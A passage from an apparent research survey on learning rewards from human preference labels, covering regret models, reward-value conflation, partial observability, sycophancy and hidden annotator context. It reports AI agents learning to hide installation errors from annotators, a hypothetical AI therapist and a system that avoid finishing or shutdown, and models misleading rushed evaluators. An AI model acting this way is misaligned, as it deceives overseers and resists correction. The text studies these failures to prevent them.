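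In this case, the agent still completes its rounds when b is 0.10 and switches at about 0.13. But the threshold shrinks as the terminal goal becomes more valuable and harder to revisit. When M is 1,000 and ε is 1/1,000, a b of just over 0.002 is enough. Marklund and colleagues prove that for any fixed minimum degree of conflation, however small, the agent stays at the instrumental goal if M is large enough and ε is small enough.

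They also show how the mixture can arise from ordinary comparisons. Suppose people score a segment by its rewards plus the value of the state where it ends. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) calls this score the bootstrapped return. If the learner assumes that people use only the segment's rewards (the partial return), and is trained on unlimited one-step comparisons that link all the states, the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant. Longer segments produce a mixture of reward and value.

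This is compatible with the finding that treating advantages as rewards can be harmless, because rewarding value encourages different behaviour from rewarding advantage. An agent rewarded for value gains from every moment it spends in a promising position, even if it makes no progress. In the three-state example, staying at the instrumental goal has an advantage of about −2.12, because the agent receives a reward of −1 and forgoes the 1.12 it could have averaged. An agent rewarded for advantage would therefore move on. Marklund and colleagues' learned reward cannot penalise a wasted action because it depends only on the agent's state, whereas Knox and colleagues' also depends on the action.

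An environment is sensitive to conflation when it has both states with high rewards that the agent cannot visit often and states with high value that the agent can visit often but whose rewards are well below average. The video game Montezuma's Revenge has both kinds. The player has to climb a ladder to get a key, and the level can end only once, but the agent can stand on the ladder indefinitely. Marklund and colleagues discuss an experiment by Ibarz and colleagues (2018) in which an agent trained on a learned reward stopped at the top of the ladder and stayed there.

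Marklund and colleagues' more serious cases are hypothetical. A therapist treating obsessive handwashing may ask a patient to resist the urge for a minute, then for longer. An AI therapist that learned from such sessions might value the one-minute exercises for their own sake and repeat them indefinitely, especially since a cured patient would stop coming. A system that people want to shut down might learn to value the steps towards shutdown and keep running so it can repeat them. The theorem covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that their exact definition of conflation is probably too strict for real systems.

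A learner can avoid confusing reward with value by estimating them separately. In *Reward Learning*, Van Roy (2025) suggests fitting both to people's choices with the bootstrapped return. In this formula, a state's reward affects the score of any segment that passes through it, while its value affects only segments that end there, so comparing the two kinds of segment helps to separate reward from value. Marklund and Van Roy show that a learner can then infer people's goals whatever those people believe about the future. But this depends on people using the bootstrapped return, and an approximate separation may not be enough, since even slight conflation can be harmful.

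### Regret for language models

Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) apply regret to step-by-step reasoning in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*. They argue that someone who judges an unfinished solution imagines how it will continue and compares it with what the writer could have done instead. She may prefer a step that has achieved nothing yet because she expects it to lead to the right answer, or reject a step that happened to work but would usually fail.

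Their method, RePO, is unrelated to the similarly named method for estimating annotators' reliability. It extends Direct Preference Optimization, which scores a step by how much more probable it is under the model in training than under the starting model. RePO also subtracts a penalty for how far the policy that generated the answer departs from the best policy in later steps, so a step scores lower if mistakes were likely to follow. When the generating policy's probabilities are unavailable, a simpler version treats each answer as the only one that policy could have produced.

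Kim and colleagues trained two small Qwen3 language models on about 16,000 synthetic preference pairs. On AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 Turbo judges the answers, the smaller model's win rate, adjusted for answer length, was 36.6% with RePO and 23.9% with Direct Preference Optimization. But Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, a method based on people's aversion to losses, reached 34.7% and beat RePO for both models on another benchmark, Arena-Hard. On mathematics problems, RePO usually beat Direct Preference Optimization but did not always beat Kahneman–Tversky Optimization.

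Another experiment tested whether RePO already favours complete solutions over unfinished ones. Kim and colleagues cut the endings off correct solutions and added 30,000 pairs in which the full solution was preferable to the shortened one. The added pairs raised the smaller model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 5.2 points with Direct Preference Optimization but barely changed it with RePO (−0.2 points).

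These experiments support regret as a training method more than as an account of why people choose what they do. The preference pairs for the chat experiments were synthetic, and those for mathematics ranked correct solutions above incorrect ones. The delivery-van comparisons are better evidence about people, although they come from a much simpler task.

### The case for keeping partial return

A designer might accept that people think about the future and still train with partial return, because it requires only a sum of rewards. To use regret, the learner has to work out the best course of action for each candidate reward function that training produces. Knox and colleagues used an approximation even in their small grid worlds, and they describe doing this for language models as a research challenge. A poor estimate of regret could introduce more error than it removes.

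A learner that assumes partial return can also learn good behaviour whether people compare partial returns or regret. It estimates rewards in the first case and advantages in the second, and maximising accurately estimated advantages gives the same best policies as maximising rewards. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) relies on this result to treat partial return as a workable option for labels based on regret. By contrast, a learner designed for regret would need people to recognise good decisions, even in tasks where they cannot tell what the best decision is.

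Designers can also ask for comparisons on which the two models nearly agree. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* does this by comparing whole trajectories instead of segments.

That 2025 paper uses simulated labels. Each label is a judgement on a whole trajectory, which makes it harder to tell which steps were good.

Knox and colleagues themselves warn against relying on partial return, because an arbitrary tendency to end tasks too early or never finish them often remains. The simpler model is also weaker when the learned function is used in new circumstances. A reward for solved problems still applies when the means of solving them change, whereas an advantage depends on the circumstances in which people judged it. If the chatbot could later fix a reader's problem directly, the annotator would no longer have a reason to want a confident answer, but a system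 that had learned to value confidence would keep giving one.

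## The label as a report of what looked good

An annotator who cares only about accuracy could have made the same 70 choices. Suppose she values a correct answer at 3 and tone at 0. She can't check the facts, but in her experience people who sound sure are usually right, so she thinks the confident answer is about 28 percentage points more likely to be correct. That makes it look better to her by about 0.85. But only the confident answer contains an error, so it is actually worse by 3.

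This is also a proxy explanation, with apparent quality as the proxy. Here the annotator is wrong about the answer itself, whereas an annotator who judges answers as means to an end can be wrong about what they will lead to.

### Choosing by expected return

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, model an annotator who sees only part of what a system did. The system passes through a sequence of states, and she gets an observation of it, such as a log file. She forms a belief about which sequences could have produced that observation, then averages their returns (total rewards), weighting each by how likely she thinks it is:

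expected return of o = Σ P(s happened, in her view, given o) × return of s

Here o is the observation and the sum runs over every sequence s. She then chooses between two observations using the Boltzmann formula, with expected returns in place of rewards. If she sees everything, this is the ordinary model of noisy rationality. In Jeon and colleagues' terms, her belief is the grounding function.

Problems arise when she chooses in this way but the learner assumes that she saw everything. If a given sequence always produces the same observation, a learner with unlimited comparisons will infer each sequence's apparent return, which is the return she would expect after seeing the observation. Training then maximises apparent return. Direct Preference Optimization has the same problem because it fits the same choices. Lang and colleagues consider their model optimistic because real people don't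 calculate expected returns, so they expect the problems to be at least as bad in practice.

### An installer that hides its errors

In one example, an AI agent has to install graphics drivers and then CUDA, a software package that requires them. The annotator sees only the log. Installing the drivers is worth 1. A successful CUDA installation adds 10, and a failed one subtracts 5. The agent can also suppress error messages, so that a failed installation leaves no trace in the log. The annotator dislikes hidden failures more than open ones, so hiding a failure subtracts another 1.

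After a hidden failure, the log contains only the message that the drivers are in place. The log would look the same if the agent had stopped after installing the drivers. If the annotator thinks the two cases are equally likely, she expects a return of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2, although the true return is −5. When a failure appears in the log, she can see that the return is −4. Hiding a failure therefore raises the return she expects by 2 but lowers the true return by 1.

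The table shows average returns in two cases. In the first, CUDA installs successfully half the time, and the annotator puts the chance of a hidden failure at 50% when the log mentions only the drivers. In the second, CUDA installs successfully 10% of the time, and she puts it at 90%.

| What the agent does | First case: true return | First case: apparent return | Second case: true return | Second case: apparent return |
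|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops after the drivers | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Installs CUDA and logs errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Installs CUDA and hides errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the first case, logging errors is best, but hiding them looks best to the annotator, so RLHF trains the agent to hide them. Once her suspicion exceeds five sixths, hiding errors no longer looks best, because a log that mentions only the drivers then looks worse to her than an error message.

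However, more suspicion does not always help. In the second case, the agent should stop after installing the drivers, because installing CUDA will probably fail. But the annotator is so suspicious that she would take the short log as a sign of a hidden failure. RLHF therefore trains the agent to attempt the CUDA installation, which fails nine times in ten, because an error message at least rules out a hidden failure.

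### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues define these two failures by comparing the trained policy with the best one. The overestimation error of a sequence is the amount by which its apparent return exceeds its true return, or zero if it doesn't. The underestimation error is the amount by which the true return exceeds the apparent return, or zero if it doesn't. A policy shows deceptive inflation if its average overestimation error and average apparent return are both higher than the best policy's. It shows overjustification if its average underestimation error and average true return are both lower than the best policy's.

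In the first case above, the average overestimation error rises from 0 to 1.5, which is deceptive inflation. In the second, the average underestimation error falls from 5.4 to 0 while the true return falls from 1 to −2.5, which is overjustification. "Deceptive" refers to the effect on the annotator, and the definition doesn't require the system to intend anything.

Overjustification can do harm even though it leaves the annotator better informed. Lang and colleagues compare it to a PhD student who spends the whole of a weekly one-hour meeting with a supervisor explaining last week's work. The explanation could have taken 15 minutes, and there is no time left to discuss what to do next.

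They prove that at least one of the two failures must occur if each sequence always produces the same observation, the trained policy maximises apparent but not true return, and the best policy does the reverse. The proof rests on a simple identity for averages:

apparent return = true return + overestimation error − underestimation error

The trained policy has a higher apparent return and a lower true return than the best policy. It must therefore have a higher overestimation error, a lower underestimation error, or both. The theorem doesn't give the size of these differences.

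The failures would disappear if the annotator knew the system's policy exactly and reasoned perfectly about it. If she knew that the agent always tried to install CUDA and always suppressed errors, she would infer from a log that mentioned only the drivers that the CUDA installation had failed. Lang and colleagues consider such an annotator unrealistic.

### What a correct model of her beliefs can recover

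Suppose the learner knows exactly what the annotator saw and believed. Her choices then determine the expected return of every observation, up to a shared constant. The true returns are still ambiguous if some change to the rewards of individual states would alter them without changing any expected return. If no such change exists, unlimited comparisons determine the true returns up to a constant, which is enough to find the best policy.

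In the CUDA example, a successful installation produces the same log and the same return, 11, whether or not the agent suppressed error messages. If the annotator thinks the two cases are equally likely, her choices show only that their returns average 11. Both returns could be 11, or the return could be 1 with normal logging and 21 with suppressed errors. A learner that inferred the second pair would train the agent to suppress errors, even with a perfect model of her beliefs.

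In a second example, an agent installs the programming language Python and then its library NumPy. NumPy normally installs without adding anything to the log, so a silent success looks the same as not trying. The agent can turn on detailed logging to prove that it succeeded, but the annotator doesn't want to read the long log. If she assumes that a silent log means success, ordinary RLHF trains the agent to skip NumPy. If she doubts that, the agent learns to produce the long log. A learner with the right belief model can recover the true returns here, because rewards are attached to states that also occur in sequences with other logs. Any change to those rewards that raised the return of a silent success and lowered that of not trying by a compensating amount would also change the expected return of some other log.

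Lang and colleagues tested both examples in two settings each, with a simulated annotator whose exact choice probabilities they gave to the learner. Ordinary RLHF did not find the best policy in any of the four settings. A learner with the correct belief model found it in three. In the fourth, a version of the CUDA example, its policy still hid errors because of the remaining ambiguity. Ambiguity also remained in one of the three successful settings, and they attributed that success to luck.

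They also construct a case where some reward functions that fit the annotator's choices lead to worse behaviour than ordinary RLHF does. But they prove that when no ambiguity remains, a small enough error in the belief model causes only a small error in the inferred returns.

### Belief models built from features

Nobody assigns a probability to every sequence of events that could have produced a log, so Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe beliefs in terms of features, the higher-level properties that people care about. Their belief model specifies which features matter, how strongly each is present in each behaviour, how strongly the annotator believes it is present in each observation, and which values she could attach to the features. The true return of a behaviour is the sum of each feature's value times its true strength,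 and her rating is the same sum calculated with the strengths she believes are present.

They apply this to code review. Suppose, using invented values, that valid code is worth 2 to the annotator and a security vulnerability is worth −6. She reads a valid program, misses its vulnerability and rates it 2. If she misses every vulnerability, her ratings carry no information about how much she minds them, and a reward function that favours vulnerable code would fit her ratings equally well.

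Now suppose she also reads a valid program with an obvious vulnerability and rates it −4. Given what she noticed in each program, a learner can infer that a vulnerability is worth −6 and lower its score for the first program from 2 to −4. This only works if she catches some vulnerabilities, though not necessarily all, and the learner can identify which ones she caught.

Lang and Forré call a belief model complete if feedback leaves no ambiguity about the true returns. One sufficient condition is that every behaviour's true feature strengths are a weighted sum of the feature strengths that the annotator believes are present given each observation. If a harmful feature can occur, this condition requires that she sometimes believes it is present.

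The value inferred for the accuracy-minded annotator in the running example depends on what the learner assumes she believed. If the learner has the information that she cares only about accuracy and saw a 28-point difference in the chance of being correct, it can divide 0.85 by 0.28 and recover a value of about 3. If it assumes a 14-point difference, it will infer about 6. If she may also value a confident tone for its own sake, these comparisons alone can't separate the two values.

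### Covering a belief model that nobody can write down

A designer cannot list all the features that an annotator cares about, let alone her beliefs about each one. Lang and Forré show that a substitute for the true belief model can be good enough. The substitute covers the true model if, for every set of values the true model allows, it can reproduce both the annotator's feedback and her true returns, even if it uses entirely different features. If the substitute is also complete, any values that reproduce her feedback will give the true returns.

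A covering model leaves at least as much ambiguity as the true one, because it allows every possibility the true model allows, and perhaps others. Lang and Forré illustrate this with a hand and a button on a two-by-two grid. The annotator sees the grid from below, so she can tell which column each is in but not which row. She wants the hand to press the button and doesn't care which way round the scene is.

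A substitute model can treat each of the 16 arrangements separately. If it requires rotated and mirrored scenes to have the same reward, and allows rewards only for pressing, no ambiguity remains. Without the symmetry requirement, adding 1 to the reward for pressing in one scene and subtracting 1 in its mirror image would cancel out in everything she sees, so her feedback could not rule out such a change.

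### Using a foundation model in place of her beliefs

Lang and Forré suggest building the substitute from a foundation model, a large network trained on broad data, such as a language model. Researchers have found that such networks represent many human concepts linearly, meaning a weighted sum of a network's internal activations indicates whether a concept is present. If that holds for the features an annotator cares about, the activations can serve as the substitute's features without anyone having to list them by hand.

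The designer would first run the foundation model on what the annotator saw and fit weights that predict her feedback from the activations, then run the model on the full record of what the system did and apply the same weights. In the CUDA example, the weights would reflect how much the annotator dislikes the failures she can see, and the full record would show the failures hidden from her. In Lang and colleagues' version of ordinary RLHF, by contrast, the reward model takes the full record as input but is trained on labels from someone who saw only the log.

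That works most simply when the annotator lacks information that skill could not supply. But an annotator comparing chatbot answers has the full text and still misses the errors. A capable foundation model might notice them, so the weights would link her approval to errors she never saw. The first step therefore needs activations that reflect her limited understanding. Lang and Forré suggest prompting the model to think like a typical human evaluator, fine-tuning it to do so, or using an earlier, less capable version of it.

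They call this the most speculative part of the proposal. A prompt may change a model's output without changing its activations in the same way. They cite studies in which activations sometimes revealed whether a statement was true even though the model's output was false. Comparisons add another difficulty because they determine ratings only up to a constant. In a foundation model, that constant may no longer be a single constant when carried over from the annotator's observations to the full record, and the resulting errors could change which behaviour looks best.

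Lang and Forré report no experiments. They recommend starting with simulated annotators whose features and beliefs are known, and checking separately whether a prompted or earlier model shares an annotator's blind spots. The evidence they cite from real people illustrates the problem but doesn't test this remedy. In work by Wen and colleagues (2024), language models misled people who had little time or expertise into overrating answers and programs.

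### Agreement with the user in 15,000 comparisons

If annotators reward what looks good, their labels should favour features that make an answer look better than it is. Agreement with the user is a likely example. Researchers call a model sycophantic when it seeks people's approval in unwanted ways, for example by endorsing their mistakes. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) examined the labels as a possible source of this behaviour.

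Sharma and colleagues took about 15,000 comparisons from hh-rlhf, a dataset that Anthropic collected to train helpful assistants. GPT-4 compared the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, which was more assertive and which better matched the user's beliefs. Each feature got a score of +1, −1 or 0, depending on which answer had more of it. The researchers then fitted the Bradley–Terry formula with a weighted sum of these scores in place of the difference in rewards. They chose the features in advance, whereas some newer methods discover them automatically.

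The fitted weights predicted 71.3% of the choices in comparisons held back for testing. A reward model with 52 billion parameters, trained on the same data, predicted about 72%. Changing a single feature shifted the chance that annotators preferred an answer by at most about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the strongest. Annotators were also more likely to prefer more truthful answers, other things being equal.

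A shift from 50% to 56% corresponds to a reward gap of only 0.24. But if τ, the weight on the RLHF penalty, is 0.1, training would multiply the odds of the favoured answer by about 11.

Sharma and colleagues got more mixed results when they optimised answers using the reward model behind Claude 2, an Anthropic language model. Some forms of sycophancy increased while others decreased. They also picked the highest-scoring answer from a set of candidates, and the chosen answers were less truthful than when they first gave the same reward model a dialogue in which the user asked for the truth. The reward model could therefore help to pick out more truthful answers, but its ordinary scores didn't fully reflect that ability.

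The regression shows which features correlate with annotators' choices, but not why. It adjusts for truthfulness only as GPT-4 judged it, so errors that GPT-4 missed could still distort the weight on agreement. The labels and models date from 2023 or earlier.

### Sycophancy in newer preference data

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) defines sycophancy as endorsing a false belief that the user has signalled, because agreeing with a user who is right is not a fault. This definition is narrower than Sharma and colleagues' feature, which covered agreement with the user's views whether or not they were correct.

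*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) accounts for whether the user's claim is valid in three datasets: hh-rlhf, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common and the size of the difference varied between datasets. Validating answers often had the largest advantage where agreement was appropriate. The paper concludes that preference data can contain pressure to agree in some places, and that the direction and strength of this pressure depend on the validity of the claim, the user's openness to correction, the subject and the annotation method.

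The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) draws a similar conclusion about training. It cites an analysis by Shapira and Benade in which sycophancy rises or falls depending on the bias in the comparisons. These results count against the idea that annotators reward flattery everywhere. Annotators may still reward it on some kinds of question, and strong optimisation may then spread the effect.

### Whether a surface feature is part of the value

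A defender of the labels can reply that people have good reason to like some surface features. A clear answer takes less time to read and is easier to use, so someone who prefers it is not mistaking clarity for quality. Automatic corrections for style could remove something people value. For example, the adjusted win rates in AlpacaEval 2 discount long answers, but a user who asked for a full explanation may have wanted a long answer. Agreement did best where it was appropriate, which also fits this reply, since annotators may have been rewarding the answer for being right.

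But an annotator can value a feature that also misleads her. She may like a confident tone and also take it as a sign of accuracy, and ordinary comparisons don't separate the two effects. A researcher could separate them with two further sets of comparisons. In the first, the annotator sees the original pairs with the errors marked. In the second, she compares a confident and a hedged version of the same answer, knowing that both are correct.

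The table shows how many confident choices in 100 each of three readings predicts, if β is 1 and a correct answer is worth 3 more to her than one with an error.

| Why she chose the confident answers | Original pairs | Errors marked | Both answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| She saw the errors but valued confidence more | 70 | 70 | 98 |
| She missed the errors and valued confidence for itself | 70 | 10 | 70 |
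| She missed the errors and took confidence as a sign of accuracy | 70 | 5 | 50 |

Marking the errors shows whether she had noticed them, but it barely distinguishes the second reading from the third. Comparing two correct answers does distinguish those readings. Marking errors requires someone who can find them, so it suits factual questions better than advice or strategy. It may also lead her to weigh accuracy more heavily than she otherwise would, because it suggests that the researcher cares about accuracy.

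A similar test works for agreement. *EvalSafetyGap* recommends varying the user's stated position, using questions with known answers, and measuring agreement separately from correctness. A researcher could show annotators the same two answers twice, once in reply to a user who believes the first and once in reply to a user who believes the second. If annotators switch to whichever answer the user believes on a question about the boiling point of water, their labels track agreement rather than truth. If they switch on a question about which film the user should watch, they may just be choosing good advice.

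## Inconsistent labels as noise, mixed reasons or no preference

The explanations so far focus on the 70 confident choices and attribute most of the 30 hedged ones to error. But the labels may also disagree because the annotator had good reasons that changed from pair to pair, and the learner didn't see the change. Or she may have had no preference on some pairs and answered only because someone asked.

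Suppose a researcher shows her the same 100 pairs again after she has forgotten her answers. The table shows how often she would give the same answer in three invented cases, each of which produces about 70 confident choices.

| Why the labels disagree | What she does | Same answer the second time |
|---|---|---|
| Random error | Picks the confident answer with a 70% chance on every pair | 58% |
| Reasons that depend on the question | Always prefers confidence on 70 of the questions and hedging on the other 30 | 100% |
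| No preference on some pairs | Guesses on 60 pairs and always picks the confident answer on the other 40 | 70% |

If her reasons depended on her mood instead of the question, she might give the same answer again only 58% of the time, as she would if she made random errors.

Random error, which β measures, does the least harm. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that if the errors are independent and follow the same reasonably well-behaved distribution for every option, unlimited comparisons will rank the options by their average value. This guarantee can fail when the variation differs between options.

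### Reasons the learner cannot see

Hidden context is anything that affects labels but is not in the learner's data, such as who the annotator is or which criterion she applied. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises American school pupils on college admissions and learns from its customers' feedback. Most customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students, so RLHF trains the chatbot to mention it less. This saves most users a little reading, but poorer students lose information they need to work out how to afford college.

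Suppose, for example, that 60% of annotators gain 1 from answer A compared with answer B, and 40% lose 3. On average A is worse by 0.6, since 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6. If each annotator picks whichever answer is better for her, A wins 60% of the comparisons. The Bradley–Terry formula converts this into a reward gap of 0.41 in A's favour, so training favours A even though it lowers average welfare.

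Mistakes would help here because their frequency reveals the size of a preference as well as its direction. If the annotators follow the Bradley–Terry formula with β = 1, those who gain 1 from A pick B by mistake 27% of the time, while those who lose 3 pick A by mistake only 5% of the time. A's share falls to 46% and B gets the higher reward, though only by 0.17. When β is above about 1.6, A gets the higher reward again, so more reliable annotators can lead the learner to an answer that is worse for the group.

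### Why the learned reward follows the Borda count

With more than two options, Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that standard preference learning ranks them by Borda count, a rule from voting theory. An option's Borda count is its average chance of winning a comparison:

Borda count of a = average over options b of P(annotator picks a over b)

This follows from how the learner fits the Bradley–Terry formula. In the best fit, the reward model predicts the same number of wins for each option as in the data. A higher reward means more predicted wins, so options that won more often get higher rewards. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, with every pair equally common.

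An option can win every majority vote and have the highest average value but still lose on Borda count. In an example from the paper, 60% of annotators value option A at 10 and the rest value it at 0. Option B is worth 3 to 90% of annotators and 1 to the other 10%, all of whom value A at 0. Everyone values option C at 2. The average values are 6 for A, 2.8 for B and 2 for C. A beats both B and C with 60% of the votes. B gets 40% against A and 90% against C, so its average is 65% compared with A's 60%. B therefore has the highest Borda count and gets the highest learned reward.

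B wins only because its wins over C count toward its score. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that Direct Preference Optimization also follows the Borda count, and that the answer it ranks highest can depend on which answers the developer sampled. In one example, two equally large groups value the first answer at 6 and 3, the second at 1 and 9, and the third at 4 each. The second answer has the highest average. With the first two answers sampled equally often, training favours the second if the third makes up 2% of the sample, but favours the first if the third makes up 4%. Collecting more data in the same proportions would not change either result.

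They found a similar effect in a survey that asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider buying an electric vehicle. They treated the four possible replies as options and estimated each reply's value to Republicans, Democrats and everyone else. The third reply won the Borda count although it was no group's favourite, while "not at all likely" had the highest average value. Changing how often each reply appeared in the comparisons also changed the Borda winner. The values came from an assumed model of choice, so the survey suggests that real patterns of opinion can produce the effect but doesn't show how often this happens in chatbot training.

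A better algorithm could not always recover the average benefit to annotators from the same labels. Suppose half the annotators gain 3 from getting B instead of A and half lose 1, so B is better by 1 on average. If half gain 1 and half lose 3 instead, B is worse by 1 on average. Annotators who always pick what is better for them split 50–50 in both cases. Shirali and colleagues show that just knowing that the same person made two of the comparisons allows an approximate correction to Direct Preference Optimization.

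A designer may not want the average anyway. The Borda count tends to give less weight to extreme values. This hurts the students who need the Pell Grant, but Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

### Learning a range of rewards for each answer

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, which gives each answer a range of possible rewards instead of a single number. In one version, the reward model outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each answer, and

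P(annotator picks A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

Here Φ(x) is the chance that a draw from a standard normal distribution falls below x. A second version, called categorical, gives each answer a probability distribution over ten fixed reward levels.

We can learn little about the range from one pair of answers. If A wins 60% of the time, the difference in means could be 0.25 with a combined standard deviation of 1, or 2.5 with a combined standard deviation of 10. Comparisons with other answers help. If two answers have means of 2 and 0 and standard deviations of 0.5, the better one should win 99.8% of the time. If the better answer's standard deviation is 3 instead, it should win only 74% of the time. The ranges don't shrink to zero as data accumulates, because they represent variation between labels, not uncertainty from a small sample.

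In a simulated test, options were numbered from 0 to 1. Each option below 0.8 had a value equal to its number. Each option above 0.8 was equally likely to be worth twice its number or nothing, so its average value was still its number. Ordinary preference learning followed the Borda count, which ranks options 0.9 and 0.4 equally. Distributional preference learning correctly assigned a wide range of values to the options above 0.8.

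The main experiment used hh-rlhf, the Anthropic dataset in which annotators judged some pairs of answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. A reward model trained on both kinds of label receives no information about which criterion applied. The researchers trained reward models from a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 language model and tested them on 187 pairs of answers to jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. Each pair had one safe answer and one harmful answer.

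| Reward model | Labels used in training | Prefers the harmful answer | Matches annotators on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and standard deviation | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and standard deviation, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
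| Categorical, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The cautious versions rate each answer by the bottom 1% of its range of scores instead of the mean. A harmful answer to a jailbreak often scores well on helpfulness and badly on harmlessness, so its range is wide. Without the cautious scoring, the distributional models preferred the harmful answer more often than the standard model did.

The researchers also calculated r², the share of the variation in reward that comes from differences between answers rather than from hidden context. The version with means and standard deviations gave an r² of 0.89 for the helpfulness labels, 0.77 for the harmlessness labels and 0.53 for the two combined. The categorical version gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Mixing the criteria lowered r² in both versions, as it should.

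However, most prompts in the harmlessness part of the original data were attempts to provoke bad behaviour, so a reward model could infer the criterion from the prompt. To make the criterion harder to detect, the researchers had GPT-3.5, a language model, relabel a random half of the data by the opposite criterion. The experiment shows that the method can detect a large, deliberate mixture, but it does not show how much hidden context ordinary datasets contain.

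A low r² doesn't identify the cause either. Siththaranjan and colleagues count random error as a kind of hidden context, and an answer could get a wide range whether annotators guessed at its rating or firmly disagreed about it. Cautious scoring also gives small groups a near-veto. If 98% of people gained 1 from an answer and 2% lost 3, the average gain would be 0.92, but the bottom 1% of the range would still be −3.

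In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) represent disagreement with several complete reward functions. They require the share of functions that prefer each answer to match the share of annotators who do. In the 60–40 case, a function that prefers A would get a weight of 0.6 and one that prefers B a weight of 0.4. The developer could train a separate policy on each, then show users several answers or let them choose a policy. This keeps the minority's view but still omits that they lose 3. Infinitely many mixtures of annotators fit the same shares, so the functions need not correspond to real groups of people.

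### Answers with no preference behind them

These methods assume that an annotator who picks an answer prefers it, at least at that moment and by some criterion. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) draw on sixty years of survey research in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* to argue that developers should check this assumption before deciding how to combine the labels. Converse reported in 1964 that when people answered the same political questions months apart, their answers on several issues were only weakly related. Offering "I don't know" as an option can greatly change survey results, which suggests that many people who gave an opinion didn't have one.

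A non-attitude is a response from someone who holds no opinion. A constructed preference is a judgement that someone forms on the spot from whatever stands out. For instance, people who read about a 90% survival rate choose differently from those who read about a 10% mortality rate. Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish both from genuine preferences and from measurement artefacts, which come from a badly designed or misread task.

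| Kind of response | How to recognise it | What to do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | Ratings of the same item vary widely over time, and nobody would plausibly care about the content | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | Ratings change when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't | Improve the question and interpret the answer with caution |
| Measurement artefact | Ratings are illogical, such as a high score for an obvious failure, or depend on the order of presentation | Fix the task or screen the annotators |
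| Genuine preference | Ratings are stable over time and across wordings, and fit the person's related views and behaviour | Train on it, and preserve disagreements between people |

Consistency checks cannot detect annotators who understand the question differently. One person may take "helpful" to mean informative and another to mean emotionally supportive. Each could be consistent in their own ratings, and their disagreement would look like a difference in values. Finding such cases requires interviews or statistical tests of whether groups respond differently to the same item.

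### Repeated greetings in PRISM

Ghafouri and colleagues applied these diagnostics to two existing datasets. One was PRISM, described in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024). For PRISM, 1,500 people from 75 countries talked to 21 language models and rated the answers on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded a score from 1 to 100, which the participants didn't see.

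Ghafouri and colleagues looked for people who had rated nearly identical exchanges more than once, and counted ratings that differed by at least 15 points as inconsistent. In the main analysis, 136 of 683 pairs of ratings (20%) were inconsistent. In a robustness check with the same similarity threshold, 55% of about 44,000 pairs were inconsistent, so the rate depends heavily on which pairs the researchers include.

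They then examined 44 inconsistent cases in which the prompt, answer and model were the same. The scores differed by 35 points on average. They classified 25 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. They called it a non-attitude when one person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. They called it a constructed preference when another person gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, because the reply could seem either balanced or evasive. A third person gave 47 and 1 to an answer that only repeated the prompt, probably because that person hadn't read it properly the first time.

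These 44 cases show that people sometimes rate the same thing very differently, but they don't show how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers selected only inconsistent ratings. The classification also depended on whether the researchers could imagine anyone having a preference about the content. They classified all 18 cases involving greetings and other routine remarks as non-attitudes, which nearly follows from their definition.

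Hidden context could also explain some cases. At the start of a conversation, PRISM participants saw up to four answers together, so someone might rate the same greeting 100 beside poor replies and 50 beside better ones. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that rating on a scale is more demanding than choosing between answers and adds noise to each person's scores.

### Equivalent prompts in PluriHarms

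In the second dataset, *PluriHarms* (2026), people in the United States rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. Nobody rated the same prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues found seven pairs of similar prompts that 100 annotators had rated. The researchers judged three pairs to be equivalent in meaning and thought one prompt was clearly more harmful in each of the other four.

In 16.7% of the 281 comparisons between equivalent prompts, the scores differed by more than 30 points. For example, one annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. In 7.9% of the 392 comparisons for the other pairs, the scores went against the expected direction by more than 15 points. Ghafouri and colleagues attribute the large differences between equivalent prompts to constructed preferences and the reversals to non-attitudes.

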